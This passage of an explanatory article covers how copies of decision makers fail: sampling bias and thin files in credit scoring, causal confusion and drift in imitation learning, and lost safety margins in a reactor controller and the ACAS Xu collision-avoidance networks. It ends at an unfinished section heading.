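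The errors on the Monedo data were smaller but still serious. When the researchers tested scorecards on approved loans, their estimates of the AUC were typically off by 0.12, which is large for scorecards whose true AUC was about 0.80, and their estimates of the bad rate were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the estimates as too optimistic, although these figures show only the size of the errors, not their direction. An AUC estimate could also be too low, because a lender that has removed the obvious bad risks is left with people who are harder to rank.

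Their remedy is to include refused applicants in the test and assign them outcomes at random, weighted by an existing scorecard's estimates. If that scorecard gives a refused applicant a 70 per cent chance of default, the test labels that person bad with probability 0.7. The test measures the new scorecard's accuracy on approved and refused applicants together, repeats the random assignment many times, and averages the results. This reduced the typical error to 0.01 for the AUC and 1.3 points for the bad rate.

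A biased scorecard can correct a biased test because even a poor scorecard usually reflects the fact that refused applicants are riskier on average. Leaving them out of the test misses this difference. In simulations, the method still did better than testing on approved loans alone when the researchers added a lot of error to the old scores. But it can't reveal a mistake that both scorecards share. If the old scorecard wrongly rates a group as very high risk, the test will mostly label its members bad and favour a new scorecard that refuses them.

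Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the value of better testing by imagining a lender that uses the test results to decide what share of applicants to approve. If the lender underestimates the share of borrowers who will default, it approves too many applicants. With an average loan of $375, and half the debt lost after a default, they calculated a gain of $29.27 per loan from better testing and $2.97 from their reject inference method. They describe the $29.27 as an improvement in profit of about 8 per cent.

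That description seems mistaken. $29.27 is 7.8 per cent of the amount lent, not of the profit. It is also more than the paper's maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 on a loan of $375. The abstract of the published version, *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the 8 per cent and gives gains of up to 5.76 cents per dollar from better testing and up to 2.07 from reject inference. Both versions rank better testing above reject inference, and the published figures are safer to use. They come from a single lender whose applicants mostly defaulted, so a mortgage bank might gain much less.

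### Thin credit files

Some applicants have what lenders call a *thin file*, a credit record too short to be informative. People whom lenders have refused in the past have had fewer chances to build a record, so one lender's blind spot can become a gap in the data that every lender uses.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, works for different groups of mortgage applicants. They linked credit reports on 50 million people to marketing data, which they used to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses. The credit bureau supplied estimates of income. To include people whose mortgage applications had failed, they counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

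The score had an AUC of 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. For the lowest-income quarter of applicants, the AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.868 for the rest. So the score distinguished good borrowers from bad ones less accurately within the disadvantaged groups, which is a different fault from rating everyone in a group too low.

Better modelling closed almost none of the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried logistic regression and two more flexible methods, trained separate models for each group, and reweighted the data so that small groups counted as much as large ones.

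The contents of the files explained much more of the gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults also made later ones harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by thickness, mortgage history and past defaults. Differences in the mix of types accounted for 46 per cent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 per cent for low-income applicants.

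More data would not necessarily close half the gap, because some of those files are uninformative for reasons other than being thin, such as a past default, which would remain in a longer file. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans didn't reduce it, and Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make some people's defaults harder to predict from any data. They did not test bank account records, which might help.

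A noisy credit score can shut out good borrowers even if it is right on average. The noisier the score, the more a sensible lender relies on the average for similar applicants. Suppose that average is 600, the cut-off is 640 and an applicant scores 700. If the lender gives the score a weight of 0.8, it estimates $0.8 \times 700 + 0.2 \times 600 = 680$ and approves the loan. If the applicant has little credit history and the weight is only 0.3, the lender estimates 630 and refuses.

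Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending on this principle and used it to estimate how approval rates would change if scores were equally precise for everyone. The rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. The rate for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores would also identify some high-risk applicants whom lenders now approve. The model holds everything else constant, and the estimates for low-income applicants rest on weaker evidence.

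Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* that US enforcement of fair-lending law gives too little attention to differences in accuracy between groups. A regulator that compares only approval rates would not find out that a score is less informative for one group than for another.

### Was the lender right to refuse?

The old lender may have been right to refuse all these applicants, in which case a new model should learn from its caution, or it may have turned away many good borrowers. Monedo's random sample makes it possible to estimate how far each is true.

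Monedo historically approved between 20 and 40 per cent of applicants, but the research data contain more approvals than refusals, so they evidently leave out many of the people it refused. If 66 per cent of all applicants and 39 per cent of approved ones were bad risks, then between 73 and 84 per cent of refused applicants were bad risks. At the 17.33 per cent interest rate that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, and with half the debt lost after each default, a lender breaks even when about 30 per cent of borrowers default, so lending to everyone Monedo refused would have lost a lot of money.

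But the same figures imply that 16 to 27 per cent of the refused applicants would have repaid. Monedo refused so many people that this group made up 28 to 64 per cent of all the good borrowers who applied. A scorecard that treats every refusal as a default learns to refuse similar people, which may be why that method did worst in the test.

It is harder to identify the good borrowers among refused applicants than to know that they exist. Liao reports in *Combating Sampling Bias* that adding guessed labels for some refused applicants let a lender approve up to 8.8 per cent more loans at a similar default rate. Part of the evidence comes from soon after the lender began using the model, when some borrowers may not yet have had time to default.

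Blattner and Nelson have evidence about mortgage applicants close to the cut-off. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and shortly before an examination, banks approve extra applicants there whom they would otherwise have refused. Among the extra borrowers who refinanced a mortgage, about 7 per cent of minority borrowers and about 6 per cent of the others defaulted within two years. Those rates were higher than the average for each group, so the banks had ranked applicants sensibly. Still, more than nine in ten of these people just below the usual cut-off kept up their payments. Whether a bank should lend to them depends on how much it earns from the loans that are repaid. Their repayment record is also weak evidence about applicants far below the cut-off, whom the banks refused even before an examination.

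## Information the decision maker had and the copy lacks

If a bank's officers refuse applicants because of court judgments that aren't in the data, a scorecard trained on the bank's loans can't take those judgments into account. A model trained directly on people's decisions has the same problem. *Unobserved information* means facts that the original decision maker used but the copy's inputs lack. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives an example in which imitation is impossible because the copy has no access to the speed limit. Suppose a driver follows the signs on a set of similar-looking roads, doing 50 on half of them and 80 on the other half. A copy that can't read the signs will drive at the wrong speed on about half the roads, however many journeys it learns from.

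A copy can also go wrong because it has an input that the decision maker ignored. If that input nearly always accompanies the decision, the copy may come to depend on it.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two models of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A's input shows the road and the dashboard, and Model B's input is the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road.

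The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking go together, so model A learns to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps out in front of model A, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the model doesn't brake. This is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a copy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of what causes them.

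To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the copy's inputs in five standard control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed it as a small number on the screen. Copies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as copies without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the copy given the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing.

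They also cite results from another team that trained two models to drive in a realistic video game. One model's input included the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so they would be weak evidence alone. But the model that was worse at prediction did better on all three driving measures, so an organisation that chose between the two models by prediction error would pick the wrong one.

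### Repeating the last action

The most common form of causal confusion may be the *copycat problem*, in which a copy learns to repeat the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The recording is a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "accelerate". A model that always repeats the previous action matches the recording at every step but one, but on the road it would never set off.

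Wen and colleagues suggest that the problem arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the copy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two successive camera frames can be enough to infer it. In six simulated robot tasks, they measured how well a separate network could predict the next action from the previous nine. The copies' actions were more predictable than the experts' in every task. In the humanoid task, the prediction error for the copy was about 3 per cent of the error for the expert. Copies whose actions were more predictable tended to perform worse, and some copies of a running robot never started to move.

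The *inertia problem* is similar, but the misleading input is speed. In driving records, a stopped car nearly always stays still for the next fraction of a second. A copy that receives its speed as an input can therefore learn that a stopped car should stay stopped. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They counted the test drives that failed because the car stood still, without trying to accelerate, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these failures rose when they trained on more hours of driving. Of the four amounts they tried (2, 10, 50 and 100 hours), 10 hours gave the best results in most scenarios.

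As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed, which pushed it to use visual clues such as traffic lights and free space. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic. A later model, described in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), almost eliminated failures from running out of time but still occasionally got stuck at traffic lights.

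### Why more data may not help

Suppose the brake light is on in exactly those frames where the driver brakes. A copy that follows the light gives every recorded action a probability of 1, so its training loss is zero. If the driver brakes for every hazard and never otherwise, a copy that follows the hazards also has a loss of zero. The recordings give no reason to prefer either copy. More hours from the same driver won't help, because the light will match the braking in those hours too. Only frames where the light is on without a hazard, or off with one, could distinguish the two copies.

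More often, the shortcut fits almost perfectly. If a rule is wrong in a fraction $e$ of frames, the lowest average loss a model can achieve by relying on that rule alone is

$$-(1-e)\log(1-e) - e\log e$$

Suppose the driver's action changes once in 1,000 frames. A model that repeats the last action then has a loss of about 0.008, while one that looks at the traffic lights but misreads them in 1 per cent of frames has a loss of about 0.056. Once a model has learned to repeat the last action, also looking at the lights can reduce its loss by at most 0.008. That reduction comes from the frames in which the driver starts or stops.

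### Drift

*Drift*, described in the first section, happens when small errors take a copy into situations the records don't cover. It can happen even if the copy relies on all the right inputs.

In the classic worst case, errors grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it precisely. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the expert's expected total cost and $J(\pi)$ the copy's. If the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert meets, then

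$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

To see why, let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance of a disagreement at step $t$ on the expert's path. The copy first leaves that path at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, it may be somewhere unfamiliar and incur the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most $T$. The $\epsilon_t$ add up to $T\epsilon$, so the total extra cost is at most $T \times T\epsilon$.

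On a journey of 100 steps with an error rate of one in 1,000, the copy would make 0.1 mistakes on average if someone put the car back on the expert's path after every mistake. Without that help, the bound allows an extra loss of up to 10. On some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the number of steps, so no one can improve the bound without further assumptions.

The first section's bound on the mismatch between source and copy is a newer result and has no squared term. According to the summary in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), the bound on the gap in total reward also falls to a tenth with ten times as many recorded runs. The two results are compatible because the older one takes the error rate as given, while the newer one describes how fast errors shrink with more runs when the model can represent the expert's policy. A copy that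 lacks the expert's information usually can't represent that policy.

### Asking the expert about the copy's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy for drift called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier records and train a new copy on everything.
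5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that does best in validation.

One test used a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. With ordinary cloning, more laps from the human player didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and had no examples of how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so its records had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and the copy learned to get free.

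With enough rounds, the guarantee improves to roughly $J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the copies reach and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, $T$.

The expert's cost, $J(\pi^*)$, is still in the formula. If a driver passes cyclists too closely, the driver's answers in step 3 will train the copy to do the same. DAgger also needs an expert who can answer. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that this is impractical in many settings. A driver, for example, would have to say how far to turn the wheel without feeling the car respond.

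DAgger can help with causal confusion as well. If model A brakes on an empty road and the light comes on, the expert will say not to brake. The new records then contain frames in which the light is on but the right action is not to brake. But in de Haan and colleagues' tests, DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers in a simple hill-driving task and tens of thousands in a hopping-robot task. Their own method trained one network to work with any subset of the inputs, tried different subsets in the simulator and kept the one that scored best. It needed only tens of trial runs in those two tasks, but it requires a score for each run.

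### Whether causal confusion is a separate problem

Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion is just drift in a more visible form. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the copy's input contained everything that influenced the expert, including the previous action, so cloning would learn the right policy given unlimited data that covered every situation. On this view, the copy fails because its data are limited or its model is too simple, and because its few errors occur where they do the most damage. A wrong "brake", for example, becomes part of the next input and leads to another.

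They support this with a test of common benchmarks, on which plain cloning did very well when the model was flexible enough. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the model can't match the expert exactly but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. In that case, a simulator and the existing records are enough to correct the drift without asking the expert anything new.

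But Spencer and colleagues accept that if the expert acted on something truly hidden from the copy, the copy can perform badly even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the brake-light case this way, with the hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. That seems right if the camera misses the hazard. If the camera captures the hazard, as it does the pedestrian in the original example, Spencer and colleagues have the better argument, although no amount of ordinary driving can meet their coverage condition if the light and the braking always agree.

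A developer can use records from the situations a copy reaches to correct drift and stop the copy from relying on many shortcuts, but those records don't supply facts that only the expert can see.

### When the copy needs a different policy

A copy that can see less than the expert could should sometimes act differently. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then drives in fog. The human drove fast because the road ahead was visibly empty. The car should slow down, but no recording shows that. This difference between what the expert and the copy can observe is called an *imitation gap*. It causes imitation to fail when the expert's behaviour isn't the best choice given what the copy can observe.

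In Grislain and colleagues' maze test, the expert always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it. The copy could see only the nearby squares, so it should have explored, but it was imitating an expert that never did. It did much worse than the best policy for its limited view. When the expert had the same limited view, cloning quickly reached that best policy. DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in the situations the copy reaches, would not have taught the copy to explore, because an expert who knows where the goal is would always answer with the shortest route. DAgger can work where the copy doesn't need to depart from the expert's behaviour.

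They then trained copies on 152,808 short recordings of real driving, restricting what some copies could see, and tested them in a simulator on 44,097 others. For each view, they compared cloning alone with cloning plus a small penalty, applied in simulated driving, for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios with at least one such event, averaged over three training runs.

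| What the copy could see | Collision: cloning | Collision: with penalty | Off road: cloning | Off road: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Within 6 metres | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Within 4 metres | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 120-degree cone, 4 metres | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Grislain and colleagues take the fact that the penalty helped as evidence of an imitation gap. The copies with the penalty also braked hard when something came into view, which the human drivers didn't need to do because they could see further ahead. But the penalty helped even when the copy could see everything recorded, and it didn't reduce collisions any more when the view was narrow. The researchers reply that even the full recording differs from what a human perceives, for example because it has no sound. Another explanation is that the penalty gave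 the copies practice in situations they had caused themselves, which would also reduce drift. The driving results don't show which explanation is right, so the maze is better evidence.

### Demonstrators who know less

One option when the expert's extra information causes trouble is to withhold it. Zisselman and colleagues did this with people who used a robot arm to push pegs into matching holes. Some demonstrators saw clear camera pictures, while others had to feel their way in because software masked the shape of the hole. Both sets of training data contained the clear pictures and differed only in the demonstrators' behaviour.

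In one experiment, the researchers trained copies on two shapes, a square and a star, and tested them on those and two new ones. They also tried adding random noise to the pictures instead of masking them. The table shows the percentage of successful insertions.

| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 100 | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
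| Some noise | 96 | 100 | 88 | 96 | 79 |
| More noise | 95 | 92 | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Heavy noise | 58 | 46 | 38 | 21 | 54 |
| Hole masked | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

The masked demonstrators taught the robot a way of searching that worked on any hole, whereas the others mostly showed it where particular shapes go. With heavy noise, both the demonstrators and the robot often failed.

Longer demonstrations don't explain the gain, at least in a second experiment with a maze game. People who could see only their immediate surroundings took 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for people who saw the whole maze. The researchers therefore trained another copy on 4,600 runs by people who saw the whole maze, to match the total number of steps in 2,000 runs by people with the restricted view. It still did worse on new mazes than the copy trained on the restricted runs.

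Their theory gives a bound in which one term grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour draws on information about the particular task and $m$ is the number of different tasks demonstrated. Cutting $I$ to a quarter halves that term, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks. This assumes the demonstrator can still do the task well. Masking the hole only slows the task, because a peg that misses can be tried again. A loan officer who can't see a court judgment can't retry the decision, so the method suits tasks where exploring does little harm.

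### Causal confusion in 2026

Causal confusion remains unsolved. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call the problem a persistent hazard of imitation learning, whether one treats it as causal confusion or drift. They note that each version has needed either its own fix or the general but demanding remedy of questioning the expert, and that nobody has shown a fix for one version works for another.

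Guo and colleagues train a small module to correct a large robot model, using the moments when a human operator takes over. If the large model plans to move 5 millimetres right and the operator moves 2 left, the correct adjustment is 7 left. A module that receives the plan as input can simply cancel the 5 and learn the operator's whole movement from scratch. They prove that training the module this way is equivalent to ordinary cloning of the operator, however much data is used. The proof doesn't show that the result must be bad, but a small module with few examples is unlikely to learn the whole task. Withholding the plan from the module avoided the problem. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a real socket rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

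Other remedies use extra information about the expert. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing Atari games or driving in a simulator, and trained copies to focus on the same parts of the picture. These copies outperformed plain cloning in both settings. The method relies on people looking at what matters, and the researchers acknowledge that experts also get distracted.

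Noisy measurements cause a related problem. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) used real vital signs from intensive care and simulated clinicians whose decisions also depended on the patient's earlier lactate level. The copies had only an imprecise reading of that level. When the measurement error changed between training and testing, as it might between two hospitals, a copy that used the reading directly became much less accurate. Bo and Ghassami also show that more data doesn't remove this copy's bias. Their alternative stayed stable by treating the reading and the earlier vital signs as two separate clues to the true level. Since the clinicians' decisions were simulated, it remains unclear how well the method would work on real ones.

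The copycat problem can still be severe, as a drone experiment from November 2026 shows. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a model on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. The model's typical error on new expert frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Lee then swapped individual inputs between frames. A different camera image or destination changed the model's command by 0.01 metres per second, whereas a different previous command changed it by 0.85. When Lee removed the previous command from the inputs, the model copied the drone's measured speed instead.

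One round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1 per cent, but further rounds and variations did no better, and the models still copied the previous command on expert frames. This may be partly due to an imitation gap, since the expert had information that the drone lacked. The camera covered only 73 degrees, and in 26 to 36 per cent of the models' decisions the drone was heading somewhere it had no valid view of, compared with 3.7 per cent for the expert. These results come from simulation, with one training run per method, so the exact rates could change. Lee raised the success rate to 52.2 per cent only by adding a separate safety program that kept a memory of recent obstacles and overrode the model's commands.

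## Unstated safety margins

Many of the people and controllers that organisations copy have no safety program like the one on Lee's drone. They stay safe by keeping some distance from a limit. If $L$ is the limit and $x$ is the value at which the person or controller operates, the *margin* is $m = L - x$. The boiler operator in the first section holds the temperature at 160 degrees because something fails at 180, so the margin is 20 degrees.

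If a procedure operates at $x$, a margin $m$ below a safety limit, a copy with error $e$ operates at $x + e$ and crosses the limit when $e$ is larger than $m$. The copy's safety therefore depends on its largest errors towards the limit, whereas training usually minimises its average error.

### How a close copy crosses a limit

One copy of the boiler operator might always run the boiler 1 degree too hot, while a second matches the operator exactly except in one hour out of 1,000, when it runs the boiler 25 degrees too hot. Training would favour the second copy because its average error is smaller (0.025 degrees against 1), as is its average squared error (0.625 against 1). But the second copy would break the boiler about every six weeks. The loss depends only on the size of an error, so running 25 degrees too cold would count just as much as running 25 degrees too hot.

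Safe demonstrations don't show where the limit is. A log of readings of 160 could come from a boiler that fails at 165 or one that fails at 400. The source may also rarely need to take special action to avoid the limit. If the operator opens a relief valve at one reading in 10,000, a copy that never opens it still agrees with the operator 99.99 per cent of the time.

Even safe demonstrations may not produce a safe copy. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, simulated a small racing car. Their expert controller broke the track's limits in 31 of 120 test drives. They added a filter that approved an action only if the car could still brake and steer back to the centre line without coming within 2 centimetres of the edge. With the filter, the expert never broke the limits. A copy trained on the filtered expert's actions, but driving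 without the filter, broke them in 24 of 360 drives.

The same team got better results by using the filter during training. After each ordinary training step, they added up to eight steps that moved the copy's proposed actions towards the nearest ones the filter would accept. The resulting copy had a violation in 1 per cent of drives, compared with 15 per cent for a plain copy of the unfiltered expert, with no loss of speed. The gain seems to have come from the data, because the training used DAgger and a copy that drove more safely in the early rounds also collected more useful situations for the expert to label. When Cao and Borrelli trained a plain copy from scratch on data collected by the copy trained with the filter, it broke the limits in 13 of 360 drives, compared with 110 for one trained on data that a plain copy had collected.

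An earlier experiment with a walking robot had a similar result. *MPC-Net* (Carius, Farshidian and Hutter, 2020) compared plain action matching with a loss that also penalised physically impossible commands, such as pushing against the ground with a foot that is in the air. Both copies learned to walk in the simplified model used for training, but the one trained by plain action matching broke the physical constraints more. In a physics simulator that enforced those constraints, it tended to fall after a few steps.

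A margin wide enough for the source may also be too narrow for the copy. Suppose the boiler's temperature varies by up to 15 degrees around the operator's target of 160. A margin of 20 covers that. A copy that inherits the target and adds up to 10 degrees of its own error can reach 185, which is 5 degrees over the limit.

### Copying a reactor controller

A nuclear reactor that follows changes in electricity demand can produce too much of its power at the top or the bottom of the core. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, studied a simulated controller that prevents this by adding boron or water. The controller has to keep the imbalance within 5 percentage points of a target. At each one-minute step, it simulates the next half hour and searches for the best sequence of additions, which can take up to a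 minute.

The team trained neural networks on about 80,000 of the controller's decisions and about 35,000 more from one round of DAgger. They tested each network on 500 new simulated runs of 48 hours, then on 175 runs with an unfamiliar pattern of demand. In the unfamiliar runs, a planned change in power could reverse with less than half an hour's notice, which never happened in training. The table gives averages over 20 training runs of each design. The third design processes fast and slow physical variables separately.

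| Controller | Difference from original's commands | Runs within the limit, familiar demand | Runs within the limit, unfamiliar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 100% |
| Basic copy | 0.99% | 94.2% | 10.2% |
| Larger copy | 0.88% | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Copy with separate processing | 0.70% | 97.4% | 24.8% |

The original has a perfect score because the researchers kept only runs that it could complete safely. The copies' failures are still real, because a safe course existed in every run.

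An error of 1 per cent can cause nearly 6 per cent of runs to fail because each run is long and a single violation is enough to fail it. A 48-hour run has 2,880 one-minute steps, so if violations were independent, a chance of one in 48,000 per step would produce the basic copy's failure rate. The larger copy matched the original's commands more closely than the basic copy did, but it stayed within the limit no more often.

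The copy learned only the answers to earlier problems, so it could not work out a response to unfamiliar demand as the original could. The original can handle a sudden reversal it has not encountered before because it simulates the consequences of each option.

### Falling back on the original

Beja-Battais and colleagues then added a check that simulates the copy's proposed commands over the next half hour at each step. The reactor follows the copy if the imbalance stays within the limit throughout; otherwise, the original controller takes over for that step.

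With this check, the basic copy stayed within the limit in 99.8 per cent of the familiar runs and 98.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The software had to call the original at only 1.6 per cent of steps under familiar demand and about 3.1 per cent under unfamiliar demand, so the combination was still about seven times as fast as the original alone in the first case and about five times as fast in the second. The rate of calls was almost the same for every design of copy, which the researchers take as a sign that a few inherently hard situations trigger most calls.

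In runs so demanding that even the original broke the limit, the basic copy's violations were 1.44 times as large as the original's. With the check, the copy's violations were about the same size as the original's.

The check doesn't guarantee safety. It covers only the next half hour, so an approved command can lead to a state where no later command can keep the system within the limit. It also relies on the simulation being accurate.

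This remedy suits margins that someone has written down. The reactor's limit is a number in the software, an accurate model of the reactor is available, and the original controller can be queried at any time. For the boiler, the software would have nothing to check the temperature against because nobody recorded the 180, and the operator may have retired.

### The aircraft table and its networks

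ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the first section, has the longest public record of what happens to a safety system after it is copied. Its designers computed a table of scores that took up hundreds of gigabytes, then reduced it to about 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues trained one large neural network to reproduce the smaller table. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had fewer near collisions than the table (1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55), but it took 50 times as long to answer.

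They therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. The small networks were slightly faster than the table, but the first version was less safe, with 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47 for an updated table.

Part of the trouble came from a safety margin in the table. To stop alerts from ending too early, the table penalised any advice of "clear of conflict" during an alert if the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, eight times the distance that counts as a near collision. The penalty dropped from full to zero at a sharp boundary, which the networks blurred because they produce continuous functions. When Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data and had ordinary software add it to the networks' scores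 afterwards, the rate fell to 1.56.

Training also weakened a second precaution, in which the system adjusts the table's scores during operation to discourage ending a strong turn too soon. The same adjustments often failed to change the networks' advice, because training had exaggerated the gaps between their best and second-best scores. After the networks were retrained to allow for this, the rate was 1.45, about the same as the table's, but they still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

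The simulations showed no overall loss of safety, but the engineers could repair the margins only because they had the formulas. If the source had been an experienced pilot who habitually held turns a little longer than seemed necessary, the engineers would have had no formula for restoring that margin.

### The search for collisions

Simulations of random encounters estimate how often a system fails, but can easily miss rare failures. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near collisions instead. They divided all possible near collisions into small groups and traced, one second at a time, the situations and advice that could have led to each group. If a path led back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, they replayed it with the real networks.

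The test conditions were easy for the system. The other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the protected aircraft followed all advice instantly. The search still usually found a collision in less than a minute.

In one case, a fast aircraft approached a slow one. The networks ordered a turn as soon as the fast one came within range, about 10 nautical miles, but the slow aircraft couldn't get out of the way. In another, the protected aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the networks turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision.

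For comparison, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same easy conditions. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch had 17 collisions on average. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have had none. The random encounters also missed collisions at more extreme speeds. In 150 million encounters at the same height, the protected aircraft never collided when flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the search found a collision with it flying at 882.

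A system can therefore lower the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. (The networks in the search were a widely used public set with slightly wider layers than those in the 2018 paper, so the simulations and the search may not describe exactly the same networks.)

### Exact copies and checked hybrids

By 2026, Boniol and colleagues had converted each of the five tables into a *binary decision diagram*, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and stores any repeated series only once. This shrank each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes without changing the advice in any state. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which the system needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

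With exact copies, Boniol and colleagues could also check the tables themselves against ten rules that earlier researchers had written to describe sensible behaviour. One rule, which requires the system to order a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, holds in all five tables. Four of the ten fail in at least one table, although earlier researchers had confirmed some of those four on a few of the networks. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the rules should count as the correct standard.

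The other approach is the hybrid from the first section, which uses the table wherever the network is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* built hybrids for two simplified public systems by comparing the network with the table at every point on the table's grid. The networks matched the table at 99.65 per cent of points for horizontal advice and 97.77 per cent for vertical advice, and the hybrids stored the table's answer for the rest. They took up about 5 and 223 megabytes respectively. A hybrid is guaranteed to match the table only at the grid points, so the system rounds a real encounter to the nearest one. A hybrid for the full system would need much more memory.

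### Which failures came from copying

An exact copy or a checked hybrid removes the faults that copying introduced but keeps every fault in the table, so it matters whether each failure came from the copying or from the table.

| Failure | Likely origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in many states that call for a turn | Copying | The table has the right advice for the same states |
| Alerts that end too early | Copying | Restoring the table's penalties reduced the problem |
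| Late switch from left turn to right turn | Probably copying | The switch came as the bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees |
| Slow aircraft unable to escape a fast one | Possibly the original design | The networks ordered a turn as soon as they could |
| Turn back into the other aircraft's path | Unknown | Nothing in the encounter points either way |
| Four broken rules | The table | The exact diagrams reproduce the table's advice |

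Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees both point directly behind the aircraft, but as inputs to a network they are at opposite ends of the range. Bak and Tran consider the jump between them a strong candidate for the cause of the collision in the third row. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* suggests that the same jump explains why its horizontal networks learned their tables less well than they might have, and proposes giving networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

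Replaying the same encounters with the table in control would easily settle the uncertain rows. If the table also lets the aircraft collide, the networks inherited the fault. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results show that the compressed system is unsafe, as their title says, but not that compression made it unsafe.

### Should a copy keep caution that nobody can explain?

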